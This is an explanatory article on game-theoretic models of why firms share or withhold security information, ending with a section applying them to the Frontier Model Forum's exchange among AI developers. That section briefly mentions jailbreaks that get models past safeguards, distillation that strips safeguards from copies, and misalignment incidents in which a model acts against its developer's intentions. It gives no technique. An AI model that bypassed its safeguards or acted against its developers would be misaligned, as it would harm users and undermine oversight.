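# The economics of sharing security information, applied to AI incidents and threats

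## Sharing security information and the problem of free riding

Companies that run computer systems learn from experience which attacks occur, which succeed, what flaws let attackers in and which defences work. Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of this knowledge among firms, sometimes with government taking part. It can make everyone safer at lower cost, because a firm can learn from an attack without suffering it. But sharing also helps competitors, and a firm may do better by using other firms' information while withholding its own. Economists began to model this conflict in the early 2000s. It now arises among the companies that build the most capable AI models, some of which exchange security information through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

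Sharing with rivals differs from incident reporting, in which a firm notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. The authority can act without telling the firm's competitors. Published information reaches everyone, including customers and attackers. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, noted that most American and European breach laws required firms to report only to an authority, while participation in the bodies through which firms share with each other was voluntary.

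In 1998 the US government began to promote Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which firms in one industry exchange security information. Telecommunications, banking, power and other essential services had become automated and interlinked, and private companies owned most of them. President Bill Clinton feared that an enemy unable to match American forces would attack these systems instead. In *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), he told officials to encourage the owners to set up an ISAC, which would collect reports from companies, remove sensitive details, and pass the results to the industry and to a new FBI warning centre. It would have no regulatory or law-enforcement role. Clinton preferred voluntary participation and reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market". The directive also ordered studies of legal liability and trade-secret protection,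 so officials already suspected that firms might have reasons to withhold information.

The telecommunications industry had an ISAC by early 2000, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications security. Banks and other financial firms had one too. In *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches* (2002), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn of the University of Maryland asked what a firm would gain by reporting truthfully to an ISAC. In particular, they asked whether ISACs would encourage free riding, in which a firm benefits from what others spend or disclose while contributing less itself. They noted that most economic research on trade associations, the organizations most similar to ISACs, assumed that members report truthfully.

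### A model with two firms

Their formal answer came in 2003. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, consider two firms, each protecting one set of information. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and would lose L₁ in a breach. Firm 2 spends x₂ and passes on a portion θ₂ of its security information. This portion, between 0 and 1, is its sharing ratio. Firm 1 therefore receives information worth θ₂x₂, and its probability of a breach, P, falls with both its own spending and what it receives. It chooses x₁ to minimise

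P(x₁, θ₂x₂)L₁ + x₁

which is its expected loss plus its spending. The firm goes on spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and colleagues simplify their model by assuming that sharing costs the sharer nothing and that neither firm gains or loses customers when the other suffers a breach. They knew that a firm can benefit from a rival's breach, but left this out to see whether sharing would break down even without that motive.

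In the simplest version, own spending and received information add up, so that a dollar's worth of one does the same job as a dollar's worth of the other. Let s₁ and s₂ be what the firms would spend with no sharing. Firm 1 wants protection worth s₁ in total and buys whatever its partner does not supply, which is s₁ − θ₂x₂. Firm 2 reasons in the same way. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone:

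x₁ = (s₁ − θ₂s₂) / (1 − θ₁θ₂)

with the same formula for firm 2 when the labels change places. Suppose each firm would spend 10 on its own, and that a firm which shares passes on half of its information.

| | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 |
| Both share | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Only firm 1 shares | 10 | 5 |

Each firm ends up with protection worth 10 in every row. When both share, for instance, each has 6.67 of its own and receives 3.33 from the other. Sharing reduces spending on security without changing the level of protection.

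Spending levels in this model are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm spends more, the other gains by spending less. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2005 with a model in which the firms' sharing levels can be strategic complements, so that when one firm shares more, it becomes worthwhile for the other to share more as well.

### Why withholding pays

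Suppose both firms have agreed to share and firm 2 breaks the agreement. Firm 1 no longer receives firm 2's information, so it raises its own spending from 6.67 to 10. It still shares half of what it knows, so firm 2 now receives 5 instead of 3.33 and cuts its own spending from 6.67 to 5. Firm 2's saving comes from firm 1's extra spending, not from withholding its own information, which was free to share.

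Withholding information benefits a firm only because each firm learns the other's sharing ratio before deciding what to spend. If firm 2 could withhold in secret, firm 1 would not react, and firm 2 would gain nothing. This odd motive is probably not the main one for real security managers, but it shows that, in theory, sharing can fail even between two firms that do not compete, have no reputation to protect and pay nothing to share.

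Gordon and colleagues state this result as Proposition 5, which has two defects in the manuscript. The printed inequality has the wrong sign, so a firm's cost appears to fall as it shares more, while the steps of the proof and the sentence after it both imply that cost rises. The proposition also makes mutual withholding the only equilibrium, which is too strong. If firm 2 shares nothing, firm 1 spends 10 whether it shares or not, so it has no reason to stop sharing. The last row of the table is therefore also an equilibrium, though a weak one, because firm 1 is indifferent. The proof misses this case because it assumes the partner's ratio is above zero. This matters little in practice, because if sharing costs anything, even an hour of an analyst's time, firm 1 will stop, leaving mutual withholding as the only equilibrium.

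### Sharing can raise or lower security

The result that sharing leaves a firm's security unchanged depends on the assumption that the firm's own spending and the information it receives add together. Gordon and colleagues also consider a breach probability of P = 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is the firm's own spending and y is the information it receives. Suppose a breach would cost the firm 100. If it receives no information, it spends 9 and faces a 10% risk of a breach, for a total expected cost of 19. If it receives information worth 3, it cuts its spending to 4, but the risk still falls to 5% and the total expected cost to 9. Two identical firms that each share three quarters of their information would both end up spending 4 and receiving information worth 3.

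Receiving information can also lead a firm to cut its own security spending so much that its risk of a breach rises. In another of the paper's examples, the breach probability is e^(−x² − 2x)/(y + 1), where x is the firm's spending and y is the value of the information it receives, and the possible loss is again 100. When the firm receives information worth 1, it cuts its spending from about 1.70 to 1.56, and the risk of a breach rises from about 0.00185 to 0.00194. The firm is still better off, because it spends 0.14 less and its expected loss rises by less than 0.01.

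The two cases differ in how much another dollar of security spending would save once the firm has used the shared information to return to its old level of risk. In the 10% example, the firm could return to 10% by spending only 1.5, and another dollar would still save it about four, so it keeps spending and ends up safer. In the other example, another dollar would save only about 95 cents, so the firm stops spending before it gets back to its old level of risk. A government that promotes sharing to reduce breaches may therefore get lower costs but slightly more breaches, and no one can predict whether it will without knowing how risk responds to spending.

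All of this assumes that shared information never makes a firm's own spending more productive. Gordon and colleagues call the alternative unrealistic, but not everyone seems to agree. A warning that names a particular flaw may make an hour of patching worthwhile, and Naghizadeh and Liu cite a 2015 paper by Gordon and others, which argues that shared information reduces uncertainty and so leads firms to invest earlier and more. If that effect dominates, a firm that shares information prompts its partner to spend more and receives some of the benefit, so the reason for withholding in this model disappears.

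### Spending too little, and a possible cure

Even if some authority stops firms from withholding information by forcing them all to share, they still spend too little on security, as Gordon and colleagues show in Proposition 4. Each firm weighs only its own losses when it sets its budget and ignores the protection that its spending gives its partner. In the example of the two firms that each spend 4 and pass on three quarters of what they know, the last dollar either firm spends saves that firm one dollar and its partner another 94 cents. Both would be better off if each spent about 5.3, which would cut the risk of a breach from 5% to roughly 3.2% and the cost per firm from 9 to 8.5.

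Firms that share information can spend too much on security as well as too little. In one of the paper's examples, the first firm spends 6.86 at equilibrium (the manuscript prints 6.99) and the second spends 6.29, but the best amounts for the pair would be 6.41 and 8.45. The second firm's spending does more good because it shares twice as large a portion of what it learns as the first firm does.

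Gordon and colleagues prove that compulsory sharing would still lower each firm's total cost, even with free riding on security budgets, as long as enforcement costs nothing. In this model, the case for a mandate is therefore stronger than the case for a voluntary club.

The remedy they examine addresses both failures. The sharing body charges each member for the losses that the other members actually suffer, and pays each member a fixed sum equal to the losses the others would be expected to suffer if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. Firm 1 now pays for firm 2's breaches as well as its own. Apart from the fixed sum, its bill equals the total cost to the pair, so anything that lowers the total also lowers its bill. It shares information because its partner's breaches now cost it money, and it spends more on security because that spending also protects its partner. If every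 member shares fully and spends the right amount, the charges and payments cancel out on average.

A real ISAC would probably struggle to run this scheme. It would have to verify the size of every loss. To set the fixed payments, it would also have to know how each member's risk responds to spending and to shared information, and how much each member stands to lose. Firms reluctant to admit a breach are unlikely to disclose this. The sums could also be large. In a body of ten members, one loss of $1 million would lead to nine charges of $1 million. Gordon and colleagues warn that a badly designed scheme could encourage breaches, and they mention subsidies tied to the amount shared, subsidised insurance and regulation as alternatives. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) surveys later models in which the central body has a smaller role, as a trusted third party that pools, anonymises and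 analyses what many firms send in.

### Firms that meet again

Members of an ISAC deal with each other for years, so a firm that withholds information now may receive none later. In the earlier example, each firm spends 6.67 when both share. If one act of withholding ends sharing for good, the firm that withholds saves 1.67 now but spends 10 instead of 6.67, or 3.33 more, in every later period. If a dollar in the next period is worth δ dollars today, those later costs are worth 3.33 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which outweighs the saving once δ exceeds one third. A firm would have to be very short-sighted to value a dollar next month, or even next year, at less than a third of a dollar today. On these numbers, the threat of losing the partner's information should be enough to sustain sharing without any system of charges.

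The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that a firm knows when its partner is withholding information. A partner that reports nothing may have had nothing to report. Naghizadeh and Liu take up this problem, and they also reintroduce what a firm loses by disclosing: staff time, reputation, share value, and business that moves to a competitor. They hold security spending fixed and study only sharing. In their simplest example, each firm gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L if it discloses itself. With ten firms, G = 1 and L = 5, each firm gets 4 if all disclose and nothing if none do. A single firm that keeps quiet while the rest disclose gets 9. Each firm does better by keeping quiet whatever the others do, even though all ten prefer full disclosure to none. With perfect detection and permanent punishment, sharing now survives only if firms value the next period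 at least five ninths as much as the present one.

Members can never perfectly detect when a firm withholds information, because the exchange exists to bring out facts that outsiders cannot check. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient firms can sustain disclosure anyway, provided that a monitor publishes imperfect ratings of each member's honesty or that members can tell each other whom they suspect. But disclosure by no one is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the proof gives no reason to expect firms to move from it to disclosure.

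### What happened in cybersecurity

Early evidence looked bad for voluntary sharing. In a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, about 48% of companies said they notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said they notified an ISAC. The second figure is a share of all respondents, so the firms that did not notify an ISAC may include nonmembers as well as members that withheld information. The survey therefore shows that little information reached ISACs, but not that members were free riding.

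Better numbers exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run since 2016 under a 2015 law. Companies and public bodies use it to exchange defensive measures and machine-readable signs of attack, known as indicators. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security.

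| Year | Participants | Indicators and measures shared (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Free riding is a poor explanation for the fall in participants. A free rider would stay connected to a free service and contribute nothing. Organisations that leave also lose the information they receive, which suggests that they did not think participating was worth the trouble. In a 2024 review, described in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the inspector general blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors, and traced most of the collapse in volume to a single federal agency that stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns.

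The concentration of contributions is closer to what the theory predicts. In 2024 one private company supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants, according to DHS OIG. But the company is a cybersecurity platform that passes on data from its own clients, so its position is unlike that of a bank or a power company. Counting indicators also doesn't show how useful they are. In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of seven federal bodies, the Commerce Department's inspectors complained that many indicators lacked the context needed to judge whether they were still relevant.

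Agencies and companies also share information outside this service, through email, written reports and meetings. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short assessment by Congress's audit office, concluded that the 2015 law had helped the exchange of threat information.

Officials say companies hold back for reasons other than the motive in the 2003 model. The Justice Department's inspectors told IC OIG that some companies expect cooperation with law enforcement to bring trouble with regulators or harm their business, and that others fear legal, competitive and antitrust problems. These are mostly leakage costs, meaning the customers, reputation or legal safety a firm loses when the information it shared becomes known. Gordon and colleagues set these costs at zero, while Naghizadeh and Liu focus on them.

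The 2015 law was meant to reduce the legal risk of sharing by protecting companies that share threat data with the government or with each other. Its original ten-year term ran out in 2025, and Congress has since alternated between letting it lapse and renewing it for short periods (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). In November 2026, 35 business groups asked for another ten years, arguing that AI systems now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders have no time to hesitate over whether sharing is legally safe. The current extension expires on December 11, 2026.

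## When one firm's sharing encourages another's

In the 2003 model, sharing is free and the two firms do not compete, yet each gains by withholding information. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms that compete for the same customers, and a firm that shares may lose some of them if the information leaks. These conditions seem less favorable to sharing, but both firms still share some information because doing so affects the prices they can charge.

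### A model of two rivals

The firms sell similar products. Each chooses how much to invest in security, t, and what portion of its security information to share, s. Once both have made these choices, they set prices. Firm i then sells

qᵢ = aᵢ − b₁pᵢ + b₂pⱼ + Bᵢ

units, where pᵢ is its own price and pⱼ its rival's. The basic demand for its product is aᵢ. The number b₁ measures how many sales it loses by raising its price, and b₂ how many it gains when its rival does. If b₂ is zero, the firms are separate monopolies. As b₂ approaches b₁, their products become interchangeable.

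Security shifts demand through Bᵢ:

Bᵢ = tᵢ − m·tⱼ + d·tⱼ·sⱼ − g(sᵢ, sⱼ)

A firm's own investment, tᵢ, reassures its customers. Its rival's investment, tⱼ, draws some of them away, and m, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly. The term d·tⱼ·sⱼ is the demand spillover, the rise in demand for a firm's product caused by its rival's sharing, sⱼ. Customers trust a firm more when they know its rival is passing on what it learns. This effect grows with the rival's investment, since a rival that has invested little has little to share. The leakage cost, g, rises with the firm's own sharing and falls with its rival's, because a leak about the rival sends some of the rival's customers to the firm.

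Information from a rival also makes security cheaper. A firm that hears of repeated breaches through one kind of firewall can avoid spending money on it.

Shared information does sometimes leak. In January 2003 Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws, of passing the company's information to third parties, and stopped dealing with it. To support the demand spillover, Gal-Or and Ghose argue that big companies buy more from security vendors whose products improve through sharing, but they offer no measurements.

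### Sharing to soften price competition

In this model, a firm's own sharing can only reduce demand for its product, through the leakage cost, but the firm can gain through prices. When firm 1 shares, demand for firm 2's product rises, so firm 2 raises its price. Some customers then prefer firm 1, which can raise its price too. Gal-Or and Ghose call the change in a firm's own demand the direct effect, and the gain from its rival's higher price the strategic effect. Their description of the direct effect as an increase in demand fits a firm's own investment and the case where both firms share, but not a firm that shares alone.

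Suppose that b₁ = 1, d = 0.5, both firms keep their investment at t = 2, and the leakage cost is g = sᵢ² − 0.5sⱼ². Call aᵢ + Bᵢ a firm's demand level. With these numbers, a firm's price is proportional to twice its own demand level plus b₂ times its rival's, and its profit rises with its price. Sharing slightly more lowers its own demand level at a rate of 2s and raises its rival's at a rate of 1 + s. The firm stops where the two effects on its price cancel:

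2 × 2s = b₂(1 + s), so s = b₂/(4 − b₂)

Each firm shares 14% of its information when b₂ = 0.5 and 29% when b₂ = 0.9. When b₂ = 0, neither firm shares anything, although both would gain if both shared. Firms that do not compete cannot benefit from weaker price competition.

Most of the benefit of sharing goes to the rival. Suppose b₂ = 0.5 and each firm's demand level is 10 before anyone shares. If firm 1 alone shares a tenth of its information, its revenue rises by 0.12 and firm 2's by 0.73.

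A security manager seems unlikely to disclose a flaw so that a competitor can charge more. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a simpler motive in their introduction: a firm that reports a breach can show its customers that it takes security seriously. Their demand equation leaves this motive out. Adding it would lead firms to share more, and would give even a monopolist a reason to share.

All sharing in the model depends on the demand spillover, d. If customers do not care whether firms share, d is zero and neither firm shares. The same happens if news of sharing alarms customers, which makes d negative. In that case, even a government that wanted the best for everyone might prefer no sharing, unless the savings on security outweighed the lost demand.

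### How sharing spreads

In the example, the amount firm 1 shares does not depend on what firm 2 shares, because investment is fixed. Once the firms can change their investment, sharing by one encourages sharing by the other. When firm 2 shares more, firm 1 sells more at a higher price, so extra security earns it more, and security also costs it less. Firm 1 therefore invests more, which gives it more information worth sharing. In the example with b₂ = 0.5, a firm that raised its investment from 2 to 3 would raise its sharing from 0.14 to 0.21. Sharing and investment are then strategic complements. A rise in one firm's investment also encourages the other to invest and share more, provided m is small enough that the investment does not take too many of the other's customers.

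In the model, one firm's sharing can also encourage another's directly, even with fixed budgets. If a leak does a firm less harm when its rival has shared too, each firm has more reason to share when the other does.

Firms share more when they compete more closely, because those with interchangeable products gain most from anything that keeps prices up. Larger firms also share more. They sell more, so they earn more from each improvement in security, invest more in it, and have more to share.

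A firm that can commit before the other chooses shares and invests more than it would if both chose at once, because it knows the other will follow. Both firms earn higher profits as a result. Gal-Or and Ghose mention that some firms pioneer disclosure while others wait and watch. They cite the growth of InfraGard, a US government programme for exchanging security information with companies, from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003. That growth is consistent with some firms leading and others following, but membership figures don't measure how much anyone shared.

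### Who would choose the right amount

Gal-Or and Ghose compare firms that act alone with an alliance that sets sharing and investment to maximise the members' joint profit, and with a planner that also counts the benefit to customers. Sharing is lowest when firms act alone, higher under the alliance and highest under the planner. The table continues the example, with b₂ = 0.5 and a demand level of 10 before sharing. Welfare is the firms' revenue plus what customers gain from buying, before subtracting the fixed cost of investment.

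| | Sharing | Price | Revenue per firm | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sharing | 0 | 6.67 | 44.4 | 177.8 |
| Firms act alone | 0.14 | 6.76 | 45.6 | 182.5 |
| Full sharing, separate prices | 1 | 7.00 | 49.0 | 196.0 |
| Full sharing, agreed prices | 1 | 10.50 | 55.1 | 165.4 |

Full sharing raises prices by 5% compared with no sharing, but customers still gain because they value the safer products more. With investment fixed, the alliance and the planner both want the level of sharing that raises demand most, which here is full sharing. When they can also choose investment, the planner invests more than the alliance because it counts the benefit to customers, so there is more information worth sharing.

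The last row shows why Gal-Or and Ghose insist that the alliance must not coordinate prices. If its members share everything and also agree on prices, welfare is lower than with no sharing. They call for legislation that lets an alliance set levels of sharing but stops its members from colluding on prices. In practice the two may be hard to separate, because firms in this model share in order to soften price competition. When one firm commits first, profits rise, and Gal-Or and Ghose themselves describe this extra profit as tacit collusion.

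They also outline a system of subsidies and taxes that would lead firms to make the choices the planner would, much like the charges and payments in the 2003 paper. The basic form of the system would require the government to know the demand for each product and the size of the spillovers. They concede that a government with this information could simply tell firms how much to invest.

### When shared knowledge cuts a rival's costs

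In the model so far, information from a rival reduces a firm's fixed security costs, which do not affect its prices. But some security costs grow with sales. A firm that outsources its security may pay according to its size, and a growing business needs more servers and licences. If shared information reduces these costs, the firm receiving it can charge less, and the firm sharing it loses some of the benefit of softer competition.

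In the example with b₂ = 0.5, if full sharing by one firm would cut the other's cost per unit by 0.5, equilibrium sharing halves from 0.14 to 0.07. If full sharing would cut that cost by 1 or more, neither firm shares.

Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that, when this effect is large enough, more sharing by one firm leads the other to share less, making sharing a strategic substitute, as in models of free riding. With the leakage cost in the example, the firms would stop sharing before reaching that point. Lower unit costs also widen both firms' profit margins, which encourages investment, so a larger saving does not always mean less sharing. But firms always have less reason to share than they would if the savings affected only fixed costs.

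### Why the two models disagree

| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of sharing | None | Customers lost through leaks |
| Competition between the firms | None | On price |
| Effect of information received | Lower risk of a breach | Higher demand and cheaper security |
| Reaction to a firm's sharing | Partner changes its spending | Rival changes its price |
| Result without outside pressure | Firms withhold | Firms share something, but too little |

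Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference mainly to the effect of security on demand, but timing also matters. In the 2003 model, withholding is profitable only because the partner sees it before setting its budget. In the basic 2005 model, firms choose sharing and investment at the same time, so this motive to withhold disappears.

The models also measure different things. Gordon and colleagues count the money a firm spends. In the 2005 model, t can also stand for the level of security a firm reaches, and shared information lets the firm reach that level for less money. A firm could therefore increase t while spending less, so the two results about investment conflict less than they seem.

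### What attackers are after

*Information Security Investment with Different Information Types* (Liu, Ji and Mookerjee, 2005) adds attackers who move from one firm to another, which neither model includes. Two firms' data are substitutes if an attacker who has stolen one set gains little from the other, and complements if each set is worth little without the other. Most data fall in between. A list of customers' addresses and a list of their bank accounts are each worth stealing, but a thief who can match them can commit more fraud. These labels describe what the data are worth to an attacker, so two firms can hold substitute data without selling similar products.

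In this model, a fraction p of the attackers who fail at one firm try the other, as do a fraction q of those who succeed. A breach costs a firm u, plus v if the same attacker breaches both firms. Firms that set their budgets separately invest too much when q is below pu/(u + 2v), because each is partly paying to divert attackers to the other. They invest too little when q is above that threshold, because each ignores the protection it gives the other. If u and v are equal and 60% of failed attackers try the second firm, the threshold for q is 20%.

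*Knowledge Sharing and Investment Decisions in Information Security* (Liu, Ji and Mookerjee, 2011) found that firms with complementary data share without outside pressure but invest too little in security. Firms with substitute data do not share, although both would be better off if they did. If a planner gets them to share, they may still invest too much, in an arms race, or too little. In both cases, the remedy is to reward firms for investing more or penalise them for investing too much. The security writer Schneier (2011) reprinted the article's abstract in *Sharing Security Information and the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

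A partner's better defences help a firm if an attacker needs both firms' data, because stopping the theft at one firm protects the other. But if either firm's data is enough, the attacker goes to the weaker firm. *Benefits and Traps of Data Exchange* (Mookerjee, Liu and Ji, 2021) compares this second case to neighbouring gas stations, where tighter security at one makes the other the easier target.

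This result conflicts with the prediction that close competitors share most. Firms that sell similar products often hold similar data, so they may have a reason to share because they compete on price and a reason to withhold because attackers can choose between them. Which reason is stronger depends on how customers and attackers behave in that industry. The term "substitutable" can also mislead, because *Information sharing and security investment for substitutable firms* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2024) applies it to firms where a breach of one harms both. Each firm then has a direct stake in the other's defences.

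### How far one firm's security affects another's

*Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks* (Hausken, 2007) describes two firms that share more and invest more when they are more interdependent, meaning that attacks and defences at one firm carry over more to the other. Hausken gives US telecommunications as an example. Sharing and investment also rise with the total level of attack up to a point, and then fall. Firms still free ride when each chooses for itself.

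Gao, Zhong and Mei (2013), in *Security investment and information sharing under an alternative security breach probability function*, changed Hausken's assumption about how attack and defence determine the risk of a breach. In their version, each firm shares

s = ρη/(2κ₁ − κ₃)

where ρ is interdependence, η is how useful the information is to the partner, κ₁ is how quickly the firm's leakage cost rises with its own sharing, and κ₃ is how far that cost falls when both share. The firm considers only the part of its partner's improvement that comes back to it. With the values in their numerical example (η = 0.95, κ₁ = 2.1, κ₃ = 1), s is about 0.3ρ, so firms with an interdependence of 0.4 each share 0.12. If ρ is zero or negative, they share nothing. A negative ρ means that stronger defences at one firm weaken the other, much as when attackers can choose between two firms with substitute data.

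Some results depend on the breach formula. In Hausken's version, firms share less when security investment becomes cheaper, because they rely more on their own defences. Gao and colleagues instead vary how much protection each dollar of investment buys, and find that this does not affect sharing.

Hausken (2017), in *Security Investment, Hacking, and Information Sharing between Firms and between Hackers*, attributes the disagreement over strategic complements and substitutes to different assumptions. A single model can produce both. *Information Security Strategies for Information-Sharing Firms Considering a Strategic Hacker* covers firms that link their systems to exchange business information, which also gives hackers more ways in. In its model, security investment and the sharing of security knowledge are strategic substitutes when the firms exchange little business information and complements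 when they exchange more.

Interdependence also affects what a government achieves by requiring firms to share. Hausken found that a planner who controls only sharing, and acts at the same time as the firms, demands an unreasonably high level of it. A planner who moves first demands less. The formulas in Gao and colleagues suggest why. With an interdependence of 0.4, the best level of sharing in their example is 0.79, but a planner who takes the firms' budgets as given demands 1.11. The firms then cut their own investment until the risk of a breach returns to what it was before. Each firm is still about 0.21 better off, in units of security spending, than if the firms had chosen for themselves, but the whole gain comes from lower costs.

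## Voluntary sharing among AI developers

AI developers' best-documented channel for sharing security information with each other is a voluntary one run by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the six members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the shared information includes who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that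 could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Forum members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. A May 2026 Forum brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and training models to close known safety gaps. These limits should reduce the worry that a rival will use a warning about a dangerous capability to build a stronger product, but they don't stop a rival from saving money by using the information as intended.

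In February 2026, the Forum reported on the first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for requests in biology and cybersecurity that could be used for good or harm. In the May brief, it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but named none.

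In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum also announced a plan to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier AI developers. It was still working on this expansion in May and does not appear to have announced the start of the trial by September.

### What the models predict

The two economic models and their successors suggest that a developer's willingness to share depends on the kind of information. The table below rates five kinds. The ratings are judgements based on the theory, and nobody has measured them. In a misalignment incident, a model acts against its developer's intentions. A near miss is an incident of this kind that is stopped before it does harm.

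| Information | Leakage cost | Benefit to all developers | Help to a rival's costs | Predicted willingness to share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of attackers or of model copying | Low | High | Small | High |
| Jailbreaks | Moderate, lower once fixed | High if they work on other models | Small | High once the sharer has fixed its own model |
| Findings of dangerous capabilities | High before release | Moderate | Small | Low before release, moderate after |
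| Safeguard techniques | Low | High | Large if they run on every query | Low if they cut the cost of each query, otherwise moderate |
| Misalignment incidents and near misses | High | Uncertain, possibly very high | Small | Lowest |

Safeguards are the clearest case in which lowering a rival's costs matters. Suppose answering a million queries costs $1,000, and a filter that checks every query adds $200. One developer finds a way to run the filter for $50. If it shares the method, a rival with the same filter saves $150 on every million queries and can cut its price. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, such savings weaken the reason to share and can remove it altogether. Sharing a set of test questions about biological weapons doesn't lower a rival's cost per query in this way, because a developer runs the test a limited number of times per model, however many customers it has.

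This prediction assumes that the rival would run a filter anyway. If the rival had no filter, adopting the cheap one would raise its costs by $50, so sharing it would not help the rival undercut the sharer on price. Developers should therefore share cheap safeguards more readily with careless rivals than with careful ones.

Attackers' ability to choose their target complicates the first two rows. Someone who wants to copy a leading model, or to get help with a weapon, may need only one developer's model and can choose the least protected. Such an attacker treats developers as substitutes, and in the 2011 model by Liu, Ji and Mookerjee, firms in that position do not share. A developer that fixes a jailbreak and keeps quiet may send misusers to other developers. But it can still be harmed, because a copied model competes with every developer, and a disaster involving one company's model could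 bring regulation and lost customers for all of them. I expect this common harm to outweigh the benefit of diverting attackers in the case of copying, but I am less certain about jailbreaks.

Developers may also share because they face a common harm. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share only if customers know about it. The Forum's exchange is confidential, so customers can see who belongs but not who contributes. If that leaves the demand spillover close to zero, the model predicts no sharing. Interdependence, as in Hausken's model, seems a likelier motive when the same jailbreak can work on several companies' AI models.

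Capability findings and misalignment incidents have high leakage costs for different reasons. A developer that reports what an unreleased model can do tells rivals how far ahead it is. A developer that reports a misalignment incident gives regulators, customers and possible plaintiffs evidence about its product. Other developers might learn a great deal from the incident, but the reporting developer gets little of that benefit.

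### The record so far

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect unauthorised copying of their models by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The copying method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copy gains abilities from the stronger model but not its safeguards. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but these companies' terms of service forbid using it to copy their models.

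The cooperation seems to have stopped at detection. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust concerns had made members wary of even discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), which quotes the testimony, goes further, saying that American companies are not collaborating to stop the copying at all. Bloomberg's report is compatible with the testimony, since companies can compare suspicious accounts without agreeing on what to do about them. An agreement to cut off the same customers would carry more legal risk because it could resemble a boycott.

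The delay may be harmful. Meserole testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

The sharing of jailbreaks and of signs of copying fits the predictions. The evidence on the other rows is thin:

- **Dangerous capabilities.** The Forum states that members shared the information the agreement covers, which includes capabilities of concern, but its examples of what they shared are vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols.
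- **Safeguards.** Members did share "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum does not explain whether these included methods that make safeguards cheaper to run, which is the case where the theory predicts withholding.
- **Misalignment.** The agreement has no separate category for incidents or near misses, although some could count as vulnerabilities or as findings about autonomy. In its May brief the Forum argues that near misses suit voluntary channels better than formal reporting, without mentioning any that members had shared.

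OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a joint exercise in 2025, but only models already on sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out. Commercial secrecy would also have kept them out, so we cannot tell from the exercise which motive mattered.

Plans for cooperation widened in September 2026. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with the other two on safety for several weeks. The three also planned a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan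 a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, names the body and says its model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which a federal agency supervises, but a body without government backing could not compel developers to join.

Common standards could also discourage free sharing. If every member has to run a filter on each query, a cheaper filter becomes more valuable to every rival, so its inventor has more reason to keep it secret or charge for it.

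### Why nobody can measure free riding

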